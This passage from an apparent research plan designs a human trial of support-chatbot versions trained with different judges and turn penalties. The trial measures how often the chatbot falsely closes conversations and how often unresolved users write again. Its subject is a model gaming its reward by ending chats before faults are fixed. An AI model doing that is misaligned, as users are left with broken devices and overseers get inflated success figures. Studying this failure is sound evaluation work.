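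The last step should be a test with real people, using three of the trained versions: one with the strict judge and no turn penalty, and one with each judge and a turn penalty of 0.1. The researchers could give participants a test device with planted faults, one of which appears only after the chat. Participants could leave whenever they liked. About 700 closed conversations per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in false closures from 10 to 15 percent, though somewhat more conversations would be needed if the training runs differ a lot.

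Two days later, the researchers would check every device, including those of people who never wrote again. This would give them the true rate of false closure and d, the share of failures that lead people to write again. A company needs to know d before it can use recontact as a reward.
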